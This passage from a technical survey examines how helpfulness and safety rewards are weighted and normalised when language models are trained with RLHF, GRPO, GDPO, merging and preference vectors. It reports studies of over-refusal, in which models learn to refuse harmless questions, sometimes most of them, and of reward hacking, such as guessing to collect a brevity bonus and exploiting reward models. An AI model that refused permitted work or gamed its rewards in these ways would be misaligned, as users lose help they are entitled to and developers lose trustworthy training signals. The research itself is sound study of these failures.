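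A simplified version of their theory explains why the model guesses. Suppose a short guess always earns a brevity bonus of w and is never correct, while a careful attempt earns 1 point with probability ρ and never earns the bonus. Guessing earns more reward on average whenever w is greater than ρ. A bonus of 0.2 is therefore harmless on problems the model solves half the time, but it teaches the model to guess on problems it solves one time in ten. In their experiments, lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another.

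They did not test a safety reward. But a refusal, like a short guess, is an easy way to earn one of the two rewards, so a weight that works for a capable policy might train a weaker one to refuse.

### A sweep of seven weights

Dai and colleagues tested seven values of ν (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and for harmlessness, so each weight has two win rates.

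Training with weights of 5, 10 and 100 over-optimised harmlessness to the detriment of helpfulness, while weights of 0.01 and 0.5 had the opposite effect. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, avoided both extremes but still improved the model less than the adaptive method Dai and colleagues proposed.

The sweep is good evidence that the choice of ν matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have been good enough. Five of the seven values were too extreme to be useful, and the sweep included none between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5. A second sweep with values such as 0.7, 1.4 and 3 would have tested fixed weights more fairly.

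The KL penalty may also have affected the results. As written, the formula for the fixed-weight runs is R − νC, which is not divided by 1 + ν, whereas the adaptive method divides by the corresponding factor. With β = 0.1 and ν = 100, the effective penalty after rescaling is about 0.001. Some of the damage at the highest weights could therefore come from the policy drifting too far rather than from too much emphasis on safety.

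The values don't carry over to other projects. If another team's reward model produced scores twice as far apart, that team would need a ν twice as large to get the same balance.

### One model per weight

There may be no single right balance between helpfulness and safety. A homework helper for children and a reference tool for toxicologists need different balances, and a company may not know in advance who will use its model.

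Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that training on one fixed weighting can give worse results than leaving the starting policy alone and picking the best of its possible responses once the desired weights are known. The second approach does better on average for any small enough β if the desired weights may differ from the ones used in training and the best response would then differ too.

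In the example about locks, with ν = 1, β = 0.25 and equal starting probabilities, the share of refusals falls from one in three to about one in 56. Someone who later wants a refusal on that prompt would have to sample dozens of responses to find one.

Gans's alternative is idealised because it finds the best response the starting policy could produce, with accurate scores and without using any resources. He also proves that training never makes the expected outcome worse when the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly.

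The direct way to offer several balances is to train several models. Zhou and colleagues did this with 10,000 examples from the BeaverTails dataset. They gave one score the weight w and the other 1 − w, trained a separate model for each w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and plotted the models' average scores on the two objectives. The Pareto optimal points among these form an estimate of the front. (It may have gaps, because a weighted sum cannot reach every compromise, as a later section explains.)

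Each MORLHF model took 13.8 GPU hours to train, so the six needed about 83. With the same steps of 0.2, three objectives would require 21 models and four would require 56. A coarser grid would require fewer models, but *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small change in the weights can change the resulting policy a lot, so the grid has to be fine.

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to train each model with less compute, based on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to show that the reward it optimizes must be β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore substitute β log(π/π_ref) for the reward model in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on annotators' choices, without reinforcement learning.

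Their version, MODPO, adds a second objective. Take a pair of responses in which annotators found one more helpful, and let Δ stand for the winner's value minus the loser's. If helpfulness has weight w and a safety reward S has weight 1 − w, the best policy satisfies

ΔR = (β/w) · Δlog(π/π_ref) − ((1 − w)/w) · ΔS

MODPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss and computes S with a separate reward model trained beforehand. If the more helpful response is much less safe, ΔS is negative and the last term increases the right-hand side. The formula can then fit the annotators' choice without the policy making the unsafe response more likely.

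Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, less than a third of MORLHF's time. In a test with simulated annotators, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because models easily learn through reinforcement learning that refusing is harmless.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that both methods still need a new model for every set of weights. It instead trains a single policy that takes the desired weights from a prefix to the prompt.

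### Merging separately trained models

Rame and colleagues found a way to cover the whole range with one model per objective. They start from the same model each time, train one copy on each reward alone, and average the parameters. For helpfulness and safety this would be

θ = (1 − a) · θ_helpful + a · θ_safe

where θ stands for the full list of a model's parameters and a is any number from 0 to 1. They call the result a rewarded soup. Changing a takes no further training, so developers can choose the balance after looking at the results.

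Averaging the models' parameters will not necessarily work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues argue that copies trained from a shared starting point stay close enough together for averaging to work. In their experiments, the merged models scored above the straight line between the two specialised models' scores.

A comparison of the merged models with MORLHF on summarisation used LLaMA-7B and two reward models per task. It measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, about 8% worse than MORLHF's 0.340, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, about 1% better than MORLHF's 1.186. Merging also required only a fraction of the training.

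Those rewards were not in sharp conflict, however, since a summary can be both complete and accurate. *VC-Soup* (2026) reports what happened with helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Plain merge | 1.624 | −0.01 |
| Trained for helpfulness on filtered data, no merge | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Filtered data and merge | 2.199 | 0.568 |

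The plain merge lowered helpfulness by about 0.75 points and raised harmlessness only to around zero. Filtering the training data for consistency between the two values, without merging, did better on both scores. Combining filtering with merging worked best.

The formula for the best policy suggests why merging has limits. Suppose π₁ is the optimal policy for one reward and π₂ for another, with the same β. Hamidieh and colleagues show that the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the two rewards is

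π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − w₁ − w₂) · π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂

When the weights add up to 1, the starting policy drops out and π* is a weighted product of the two trained policies. Computing π* exactly requires averaging their log-probabilities, and averaging their parameters only approximates this. The further apart training has moved the two models, the less reason there is to expect the approximation to hold. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) likewise warns that merging very different models can give poor results on every objective.

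PoEM, the method of Hamidieh and colleagues, uses the product directly by combining the log-probabilities from all the models for each new token. This is still an approximation, because the formula applies to whole responses, not single tokens. When the target was a combination of rewards that the models had already learned separately, PoEM recovered most of the gain from training on the combination, and its errors were often no larger than the difference between two training runs. Most of the language models tested had only 0.6 billion parameters. PoEM must run every component model for every token, so it moves much of the computation from training to use.

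### Preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add one more step to merging. For each objective they train two models with DPO, one on the annotators' choices and one on the same choices reversed. This gives them a helpful model, an unhelpful one, a harmless one and a harmful one. Subtracting parameters gives a preference vector for each objective,

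φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

and the final model is

θ = θ_base + η₁ · φ_helpful + η₂ · φ_harmless

The coefficients η₁ and η₂ serve as the weights, and changing them takes seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, using only the helpful and harmless models' changes from the base gave scores of 1.454 for helpfulness and 1.265 for harmlessness. The full vectors, which also use the reversed models, raised these to 2.003 and 3.250.

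Liang and colleagues compared their method with a rewarded soup and Safe RLHF, the adaptive method of Dai and colleagues. GPT-4o graded the responses, and human participants ranked the methods' responses to a small set of questions. The refusal rate is the share of harmless factual questions that a model refused to answer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewarded soup | Safe RLHF | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
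| Helpfulness (GPT-4o) | 5.810 | 5.936 | 6.092 |
| Harmlessness (GPT-4o) | 8.604 | 8.436 | 8.043 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 18.9% | 21.2% | 10.1% |
| Human win rate, helpfulness | 38.4% | 31.8% | 77.5% |
| Human win rate, harmlessness | 58.6% | 55.0% | 52.2% |
| Training time on eight H100 GPUs | 31 hours | 19 hours | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave more helpful responses and fewer needless refusals, but the responses were somewhat less harmless. The soup was competitive with Safe RLHF, although it balanced the two objectives with a simple merge instead of an adaptive weight. On the study's two other base models, GPT-4o rated the soup higher than Safe RLHF on both objectives.

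The low refusal rate is probably due more to DPO than to the vectors. The soup and Safe RLHF both used PPO. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors from PPO-trained models, the harmlessness score rose from 3.250 with DPO to 5.926, but the model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. Two simpler baselines that used DPO without vectors refused fewer than 7%, though GPT-4o rated them as much less harmless.

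This method still requires choosing the coefficients. Liang and colleagues tried several values on a validation set, found that scores peaked near η = 1, and used 1 for both objectives. They describe finding the best values as an open problem. Adding vectors for other objectives can also lower both scores. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding one for psychological support and one for honesty reduced helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

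## Why a weight on paper differs from its effect in training

How much helpfulness and safety each influence training depends on their weights, but also on how widely each score varies, when the algorithm rescales the scores, and how easily the policy can raise each one. The two may therefore count unequally even when a developer sets both weights to 1.

### Scores with different spreads

Suppose four responses to one prompt score −3, −1, 1 and 3 on helpfulness and 1, 0, 1 and 0 on safety, where 1 means safe. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is 2.24 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, so nominal weights of 1:1 give helpfulness roughly 4.5 times as much influence as safety.

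The table shows the advantages computed in two ways. GRPO adds the two scores and then normalises the total. The other method normalises each score before adding them.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | **1.45** |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | **1.21** | 0.34 |

Adding first gives the largest advantage to response 4, which is the most helpful but is unsafe. Normalising first favours response 3, which is safe and fairly helpful.

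Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a formula for this effect. In a large group, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is

(σ_i² + covariances of reward i with the other rewards) / (σ_i · σ_total)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ_total that of the sum. For the four responses it comes to 0.98 for helpfulness and −0.24 for safety. The negative sign means that these updates, on balance, make safe responses less likely, even though safety has a positive weight. If each score is normalised first, both correlations are 0.53.

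GRPO is working correctly here. Response 4 totals 3 and response 3 totals 2, so a developer who values a point of helpfulness as much as a point of safety should prefer response 4. But learned scores have arbitrary units, and few developers could say what a point is worth.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English instead. When the target language was Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO. It was 5.6% when they normalised each reward separately.

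Two further tests suggest that the problem can also be prevented without separate normalisation within each group. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward brought the share down to 1.2% even with GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older dataset, and kept those values fixed. This prevented the problem almost as well, although the right values differed between datasets. The rewards needed a reasonable scale, which DeepMind had tried to give Sparrow's scores with running averages.

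### Bounded scores

Another remedy is to limit how far a score can go. Fu and colleagues proposed a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the raw reward r with

σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference.

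If r_ref is 0, the four helpfulness scores become 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. Their standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 0.36, compared with 0.5 for safety. PAR therefore gives the two scores comparable influence, though safety has slightly more.

Bounding the helpfulness score so that any two responses differ by less than 1 also means that a penalty of 1 is enough to keep every unsafe response below every safe one. With an unbounded score, a high enough helpfulness reward can outweigh the penalty.

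However, PAR flattens differences between high rewards, so leads of 5 and 8 over the reference become 0.993 and 0.9997. Fu and colleagues want this because they found that a policy is most likely to be exploiting the reward model when rewards are very high. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% with the raw reward and 70.8% with PAR. Standardising the reward with a running mean and standard deviation gave 0.03%, so correcting the scale did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

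These experiments used a single reward, so the argument for using PAR in a sum of helpfulness and safety rewards rests on the arithmetic above. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's value comes from making the critic easier to train.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, examined a second problem, which occurs even when all rewards have the same range. Take two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the advantages −0.71 and 0.71. A response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than a response that earns one. (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation. Dividing by n would give −1 and 1 in both groups.)

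The same problem affects the weights. In a group of two responses, they determine which one scores higher after GRPO's normalization, but not the size of the difference. Suppose one response is helpful but unsafe and the other is safe but unhelpful. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.99 on safety, the totals are 1 and 0.99, which GRPO again turns into 0.71 and −0.71. The developer would get the same update by giving safety no weight.

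Larger groups preserve more information, but not all of it. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the rewards first makes responses with the same weighted sum indistinguishable, even when their individual rewards differ.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, GDPO, changes the order of operations. It first normalises each reward k within the group of responses to a prompt:

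A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

It then adds the results with their weights:

A_sum = w₁A₁ + … + w_nA_n

Finally, it normalises the sum over the whole batch, which contains the responses to many prompts:

A = (A_sum − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The last step keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it. The first two steps are also the core of MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues had published a few months earlier with equal weights.

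Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 now give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.99, the advantages shrink to ±0.007 because the two responses have nearly equal totals.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. This is wrong when the weights are equal, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the normalised values are exact opposites and add up to zero. If every sampled response is either a helpful but unsafe answer or a safe but useless refusal, equal weights produce no update with GRPO or GDPO.

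Strong conflict between rewards can therefore leave a model almost unchanged by training. In one experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, a reward model that gave higher scores to long answers was combined with a function that rewarded moderate length. Training Qwen with MO-GRPO moved its two scores only from 5.55 and 0.42 to 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this lack of change the right outcome when both rewards matter, though a developer who had paid for the training might disagree.

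Normalisation also changes how the weights relate to the KL penalty. Without it, doubling all the weights amounts to halving β, but in GRPO and GDPO doubling them has practically no effect, because normalisation divides out the common factor.

### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. On average over five runs, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, with increases of 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correctly formatted outputs.

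They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the smaller model scored 0% on format. This may be because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When all responses are equally correct and differ only in format, ordinary GRPO scales up the format signal, while the version without the division leaves it small.

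In mathematics, a response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 23.1% of AIME competition problems after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with GDPO. The share of responses over the limit was 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO kept more responses within the limit in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, less accurate in four and tied in one.

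Later work has found smaller gains or none. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models with seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. The paper's own method scored 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO. It keeps the plain sum of rewards but divides it by a number based on the correlations between them, so that a reward with large units does not determine the size of the update. The division does not change the balance between rewards within a group, so in the example with four responses, the unsafe response 4 would still come first.

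*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from training runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a single combined reward that gave credit for secondary goals only when the answer was correct. Its explanation is that normalising every reward diluted the correctness signal. One of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the algorithm. The risk is still real, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges minor rewards as readily as important ones.

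*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other in the update. This seems right. GDPO makes the units of a weight clearer, but someone still has to choose the weight.

### When safety scores barely vary

With separate normalisation, a group whose responses all have the same safety score gets a safety term of zero, whatever its weight. This does no harm when all the responses are safe, but when all of them are unsafe, the update depends only on the helpfulness term, and training makes the policy better at answering the harmful request.

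Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculated how often a group provides a safety signal. If the policy gives a safe response with probability p, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response to a prompt is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and 8% when p is 0.01. The safety signal is therefore rarest on the prompts where the policy is most often unsafe. In experiments with safe-or-unsafe rewards, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

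Chen and colleagues' remedy includes training the policy directly on a prepared safe response to each harmful prompt, which works even when the policy never produces one itself. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 15.5% after GRPO and 1.9% with the full method. The full method also changed the reward and the KL penalty, among other things, so the prepared responses may not account for all of the improvement. A graded cost could also help, since it can distinguish a very harmful response from a mildly harmful one.

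Graded scores also cause problems when they are nearly equal. Suppose four harmless answers about boiling an egg get safety scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. The differences are almost certainly noise, but normalising divides them by a standard deviation of only 0.007, so the gap between the first and third answers becomes 2.8 points. In the earlier example, helpfulness scores ranging from −3 to 3 span only 2.7 points after normalising. With equal weights, noise in the safety score could therefore decide which answer the policy learns.

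*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows theoretically that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's normalised gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. Reducing the variance to a hundredth raises this minimum a hundredfold. GRPO has this problem when it normalises the total reward, and normalising each reward term separately extends it to every term. Using a fixed scale avoids the problem because small reward differences stay small.

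### Safety as one channel among several

*SafeCRS* (2026), on conversational recommender systems, separately normalises scores for relevance, safety and the number of recommendations before taking a weighted sum. The usual problem was reversed in this case, because the denser safety and format rewards could overwhelm the sparse relevance reward.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, object to treating safety as one reward channel among several. They trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients, where a safety violation might be agreeing that a patient who has already taken their pills should take more. Their GDPO baseline had five channels, one of which was safety, so a conversation with a violation could still get a positive advantage if it did well enough on the other four.

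If one conversation in a group of ten contains a violation, its normalised safety score is −3. If it also scores 0.8 standard deviations above the group mean on each of the other four channels, those add 3.2, so its total is 0.2 and training makes it more likely. If nine of the ten contain violations, each of those nine gets only −0.33 on safety, although the safe conversation gets +3.

Song and colleagues' method, T²-GRPO, instead gives every violating conversation a fixed negative advantage, whatever its other scores. It also uses ranks in place of standard deviations and gives separate credit for each turn of the conversation. The violation rate on held-out scenarios was 11.5% with GRPO, 7.6% with GDPO and 2.1% with T²-GRPO. Adding only the fixed negative advantage to GDPO reduced the rate to 2.8%, but the score for quality of care fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The other changes raised that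 score to 0.82 in the full method.

The objection is sound for equal weights, which the baseline used. Song and colleagues did not test GDPO with a larger safety weight. In a group of ten, two normalised scores can differ by at most about 4.5, so the other four channels can give an unsafe conversation a lead of at most 18. The normalised safety scores of safe and unsafe conversations differ by at least 2. A safety weight above 9 would therefore have ranked every safe conversation above every unsafe one, though it might also have left the other goals with too little influence. Increasing the penalty instead would have had no effect, because normalisation cancels the increase.

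### Easy and hard rewards

Even when two rewards are on the same scale, a weight may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score fell at first.

They then tried to make length less important for DeepSeek-R1-7B by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

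The reason may be the same one that made short guesses rewarding in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Suppose a long solution is correct 60% of the time and a short one is correct less often, but the short one always earns the length reward and the long one never does. With a weight of 1, the short solution always has the higher expected reward. Halving the weight to 0.5 changes this only on problems where the short solution is correct less than 10% of the time.

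Liu and colleagues next gave the length reward only when the answer was correct, so a short wrong answer gets no reward. A short solution is then worthwhile only if it is correct more than 30% of the time at a weight of 1, or more than 40% at a weight of 0.5. The table gives their AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with both weights at 1.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
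| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition, both models were more accurate on AIME but kept to the length limit less strictly. On the other four benchmarks, the condition never improved GRPO's accuracy, while it improved GDPO's on two, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on one. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

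In other experiments, the effect of changing weights varied. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the trade-off between quality measures went in the same direction even when the weights favored the opposite one. Weighting failed completely with Llama and partly worked with Qwen. It worked better in *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which used GDPO to train models that turn music files into code. With no weight on readability, the code reproduced the music more closely but often listed it note by note. Raising the weight made the code more readable but less faithful. Neither reward was close to its maximum, so both still had room to increase. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) addresses the gap between a weight and its effect by reweighting advantages according to how far the policy has already mastered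 each reward.

None of these difficulty experiments tested safety. The imbalance probably carries over to safety, where refusing would be the easy way to earn the reward. If a refusal scores even slightly higher on safety than a careful answer, halving the safety weight may barely change an over-cautious policy.

Liu and colleagues' condition transfers less directly, because rewarding safety only when a response is also helpful would give nothing to a good refusal of the serial-killer question. The condition makes sense on harmless prompts, where the right response is both safe and helpful. For harmful prompts, developers can reverse it and reward helpfulness only when the response is safe, using the gates that a later section describes. But an easy refusal still gets the full safety reward, so the condition alone does not push the policy toward safe answers that are also useful.

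## What a weighted sum can miss or conceal

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each scored from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and safety. Response A is a full answer that ignores safety and scores (10, 0). Response B is a flat refusal and scores (0, 10). Response C is a cautious partial answer and scores (4, 4). C is Pareto optimal among the three, since A is less safe and B is less helpful. Many developers would prefer C, but no weighted sum selects it.

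If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A totals 10w, B totals 10(1 − w) and C totals 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so A or B always totals at least 5. In the earlier example about locks, each response had the highest total for some weight, but another prompt needed a different weight. Here there is only one prompt, and no weight gives C the highest total.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example about mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. But if that site holds too little of each mineral, no pair of prices per kilo makes it the most valuable of the three.

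### Supporting lines and dents in the front

Each response can be plotted as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a line with slope −w/(1 − w). The highest available sum corresponds to the outermost of these parallel lines that still touches an available point. This is a supporting line, meaning that no available point lies beyond it. Changing the weights tilts the line, so a weighted sum can select a point only if some supporting line passes through it.

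No supporting line passes through C. With equal weights, every point on the line through C totals 8, while A and B lie beyond it with totals of 10. Tilting the line enough to bring A behind it leaves B even further beyond it, and vice versa. C sits in a dent between A and B, which mathematicians call a concave part of the front.

As w rises from 0 to 1, the line touches B until w reaches 0.5, then touches A. A developer who tunes the weight on such a front sees the policy jump from one extreme to the other. If C scored (6, 6) instead, the front would bulge outwards at C, which would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

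### How mixing responses fills the dent

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues use this geometry to argue against fixed weights for language models. They write that a sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", citing Roijers and colleagues and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021).

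The geometry is right, but a language model samples its responses, so a policy can give A half the time and B half the time. That policy averages (5, 5), which beats C on both scores. If only averages count, C is no longer Pareto optimal, and it doesn't matter that maximizing a weighted sum never selects it.

The same reasoning works for any number of responses. A policy's average score is

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

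which is linear in the probabilities. Using one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p therefore gives a pair of averages on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable averages contains the whole line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex. A convex set has no dents, and a supporting line passes through every point on its boundary.

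Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that if policies may choose actions at random, maximizing weighted sums with positive weights finds all the Pareto optimal policies and no others. If policies must be deterministic, this method can miss some. Roijers and colleagues had already reached much the same conclusion by showing that mixtures of the policies found with weighted sums fill in the rest of the front. The survey that Lu and colleagues cite therefore supports their claim only for deterministic policies.

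Even a deterministic policy can sometimes fill a dent. In another example from the survey, an agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) is better than always taking (1, 1), unless the agent discounts later rewards too heavily. A dialogue model could do something similar by giving full answers to half its prompts and refusing the other half.

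Mixing gives the developer little control over where the policy ends up. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 5, so (5, 5) and (9, 1) score the same. At any other weight, pure A or pure B scores highest. Such ties are normal in these problems. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the achievable averages form a shape with flat faces and that, for any weights, some corner of it is optimal.

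In RLHF, the KL penalty breaks the tie. Under the best policy, the odds of A against B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((20w − 10)/β), so they don't change at w = 0.5. If the odds started even and β = 1, raising w to 0.6 makes A about seven times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, raising w to just 0.51 has the same effect, so a developer who wanted an even mixture would have to set the weight very precisely. C stays uncommon at every weight. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, its share never exceeds 16%.

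### Limited networks and imperfect training

The convexity argument assumes that the network can represent the mixed policy and that training finds it. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states both assumptions explicitly. It trains a single language model that takes the desired weights as an input, and proves that weighted sums recover the entire front if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training maximizes the weighted sum for every set of weights.

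They consider these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic. Their method freezes the original model and trains only a small addition to each layer, of rank 10 for two objectives. Such a small addition cannot produce every possible distribution over responses.

The fronts in their experiments bulged outwards, as the theorem predicts. But where they trained with weighted sums, this is weak evidence that the true front has no dents, because a weighted sum tends to skip any dents.

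*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows how limited capacity can create dents in the trade-off frontier. The paper studies a linear network that learns k prediction tasks from the same inputs. A shared layer compresses the input to q numbers, and the network computes each task's prediction from those numbers. The tasks compete for the shared layer's capacity when q is smaller than k. If q is at least k, the network can do as well as possible on every task at once, and any positive weights lead to that result.

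When q = 1, every prediction is a multiple of the same number. The multiple can be positive or negative, and each pattern of signs produces its own surface of achievable errors. Where two surfaces meet, they can form a valley with a balanced, Pareto optimal solution at the bottom. No weights can select that solution when the surfaces' slopes differ, because the weights would have to match both slopes at once.

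Hu and colleagues proved that, for q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front only if one can flip the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. This is very unlikely when there are many tasks. If the ideal predictions for k tasks are drawn at random, the probability that such flips exist shrinks roughly as 2^(−k²).

They also trained 100,000 such networks to predict three torques in a robotics dataset, each with random weights on the three tasks. The solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two tasks, and none fell in a large region of balanced solutions. Two methods that compute each update from the tasks' separate gradients found balanced solutions.

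These results apply only in part to helpfulness and safety. With two tasks, flipping one sign can always remove a negative correlation. The theorem of Hu and colleagues then implies that weighted sums reach the whole front, so their counterexample needs at least three objectives. They also studied only linear networks, and only the smallest and largest values of q at which tasks compete. Finally, no network can write one response that both answers and refuses the serial-killer question, even though a large enough network can fit several prediction tasks perfectly.

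Plain sums have done well in practice. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the tasks' losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat more complex optimisers in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues value such findings but argue that the field lacks a theory to explain them. Neither study tested helpfulness and safety in a dialogue model.

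Lu and colleagues also argue that a language model's scores are a highly non-linear function of its parameters. This is true, but it doesn't imply a dent. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ gives A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise. Its average scores are 10σ(θ) and 10(1 − σ(θ)). Both are non-linear in θ, yet together they trace a straight line from B to A.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, but the optimisation landscape of the network's parameters is generally far from convex. The risk is therefore that training gets stuck before it reaches the best policy for the chosen weights. Changing the weights during training might help, but that would need to be tested experimentally.

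Hu and colleagues also propose fixing dents by keeping two trained networks and choosing between them at random for each input. The average loss is then a weighted average of the two networks' losses, so the achievable set becomes convex again. For dialogue, this would mean storing two models and picking one at random before each response.

### Safe on average or safe every time

A developer may strongly object to a coin toss, because half the answers in the mixture that averages (5, 5) are wholly unsafe and the other half are useless, while C's answers are all middling. Roijers and colleagues raise a similar objection about medicine, where tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

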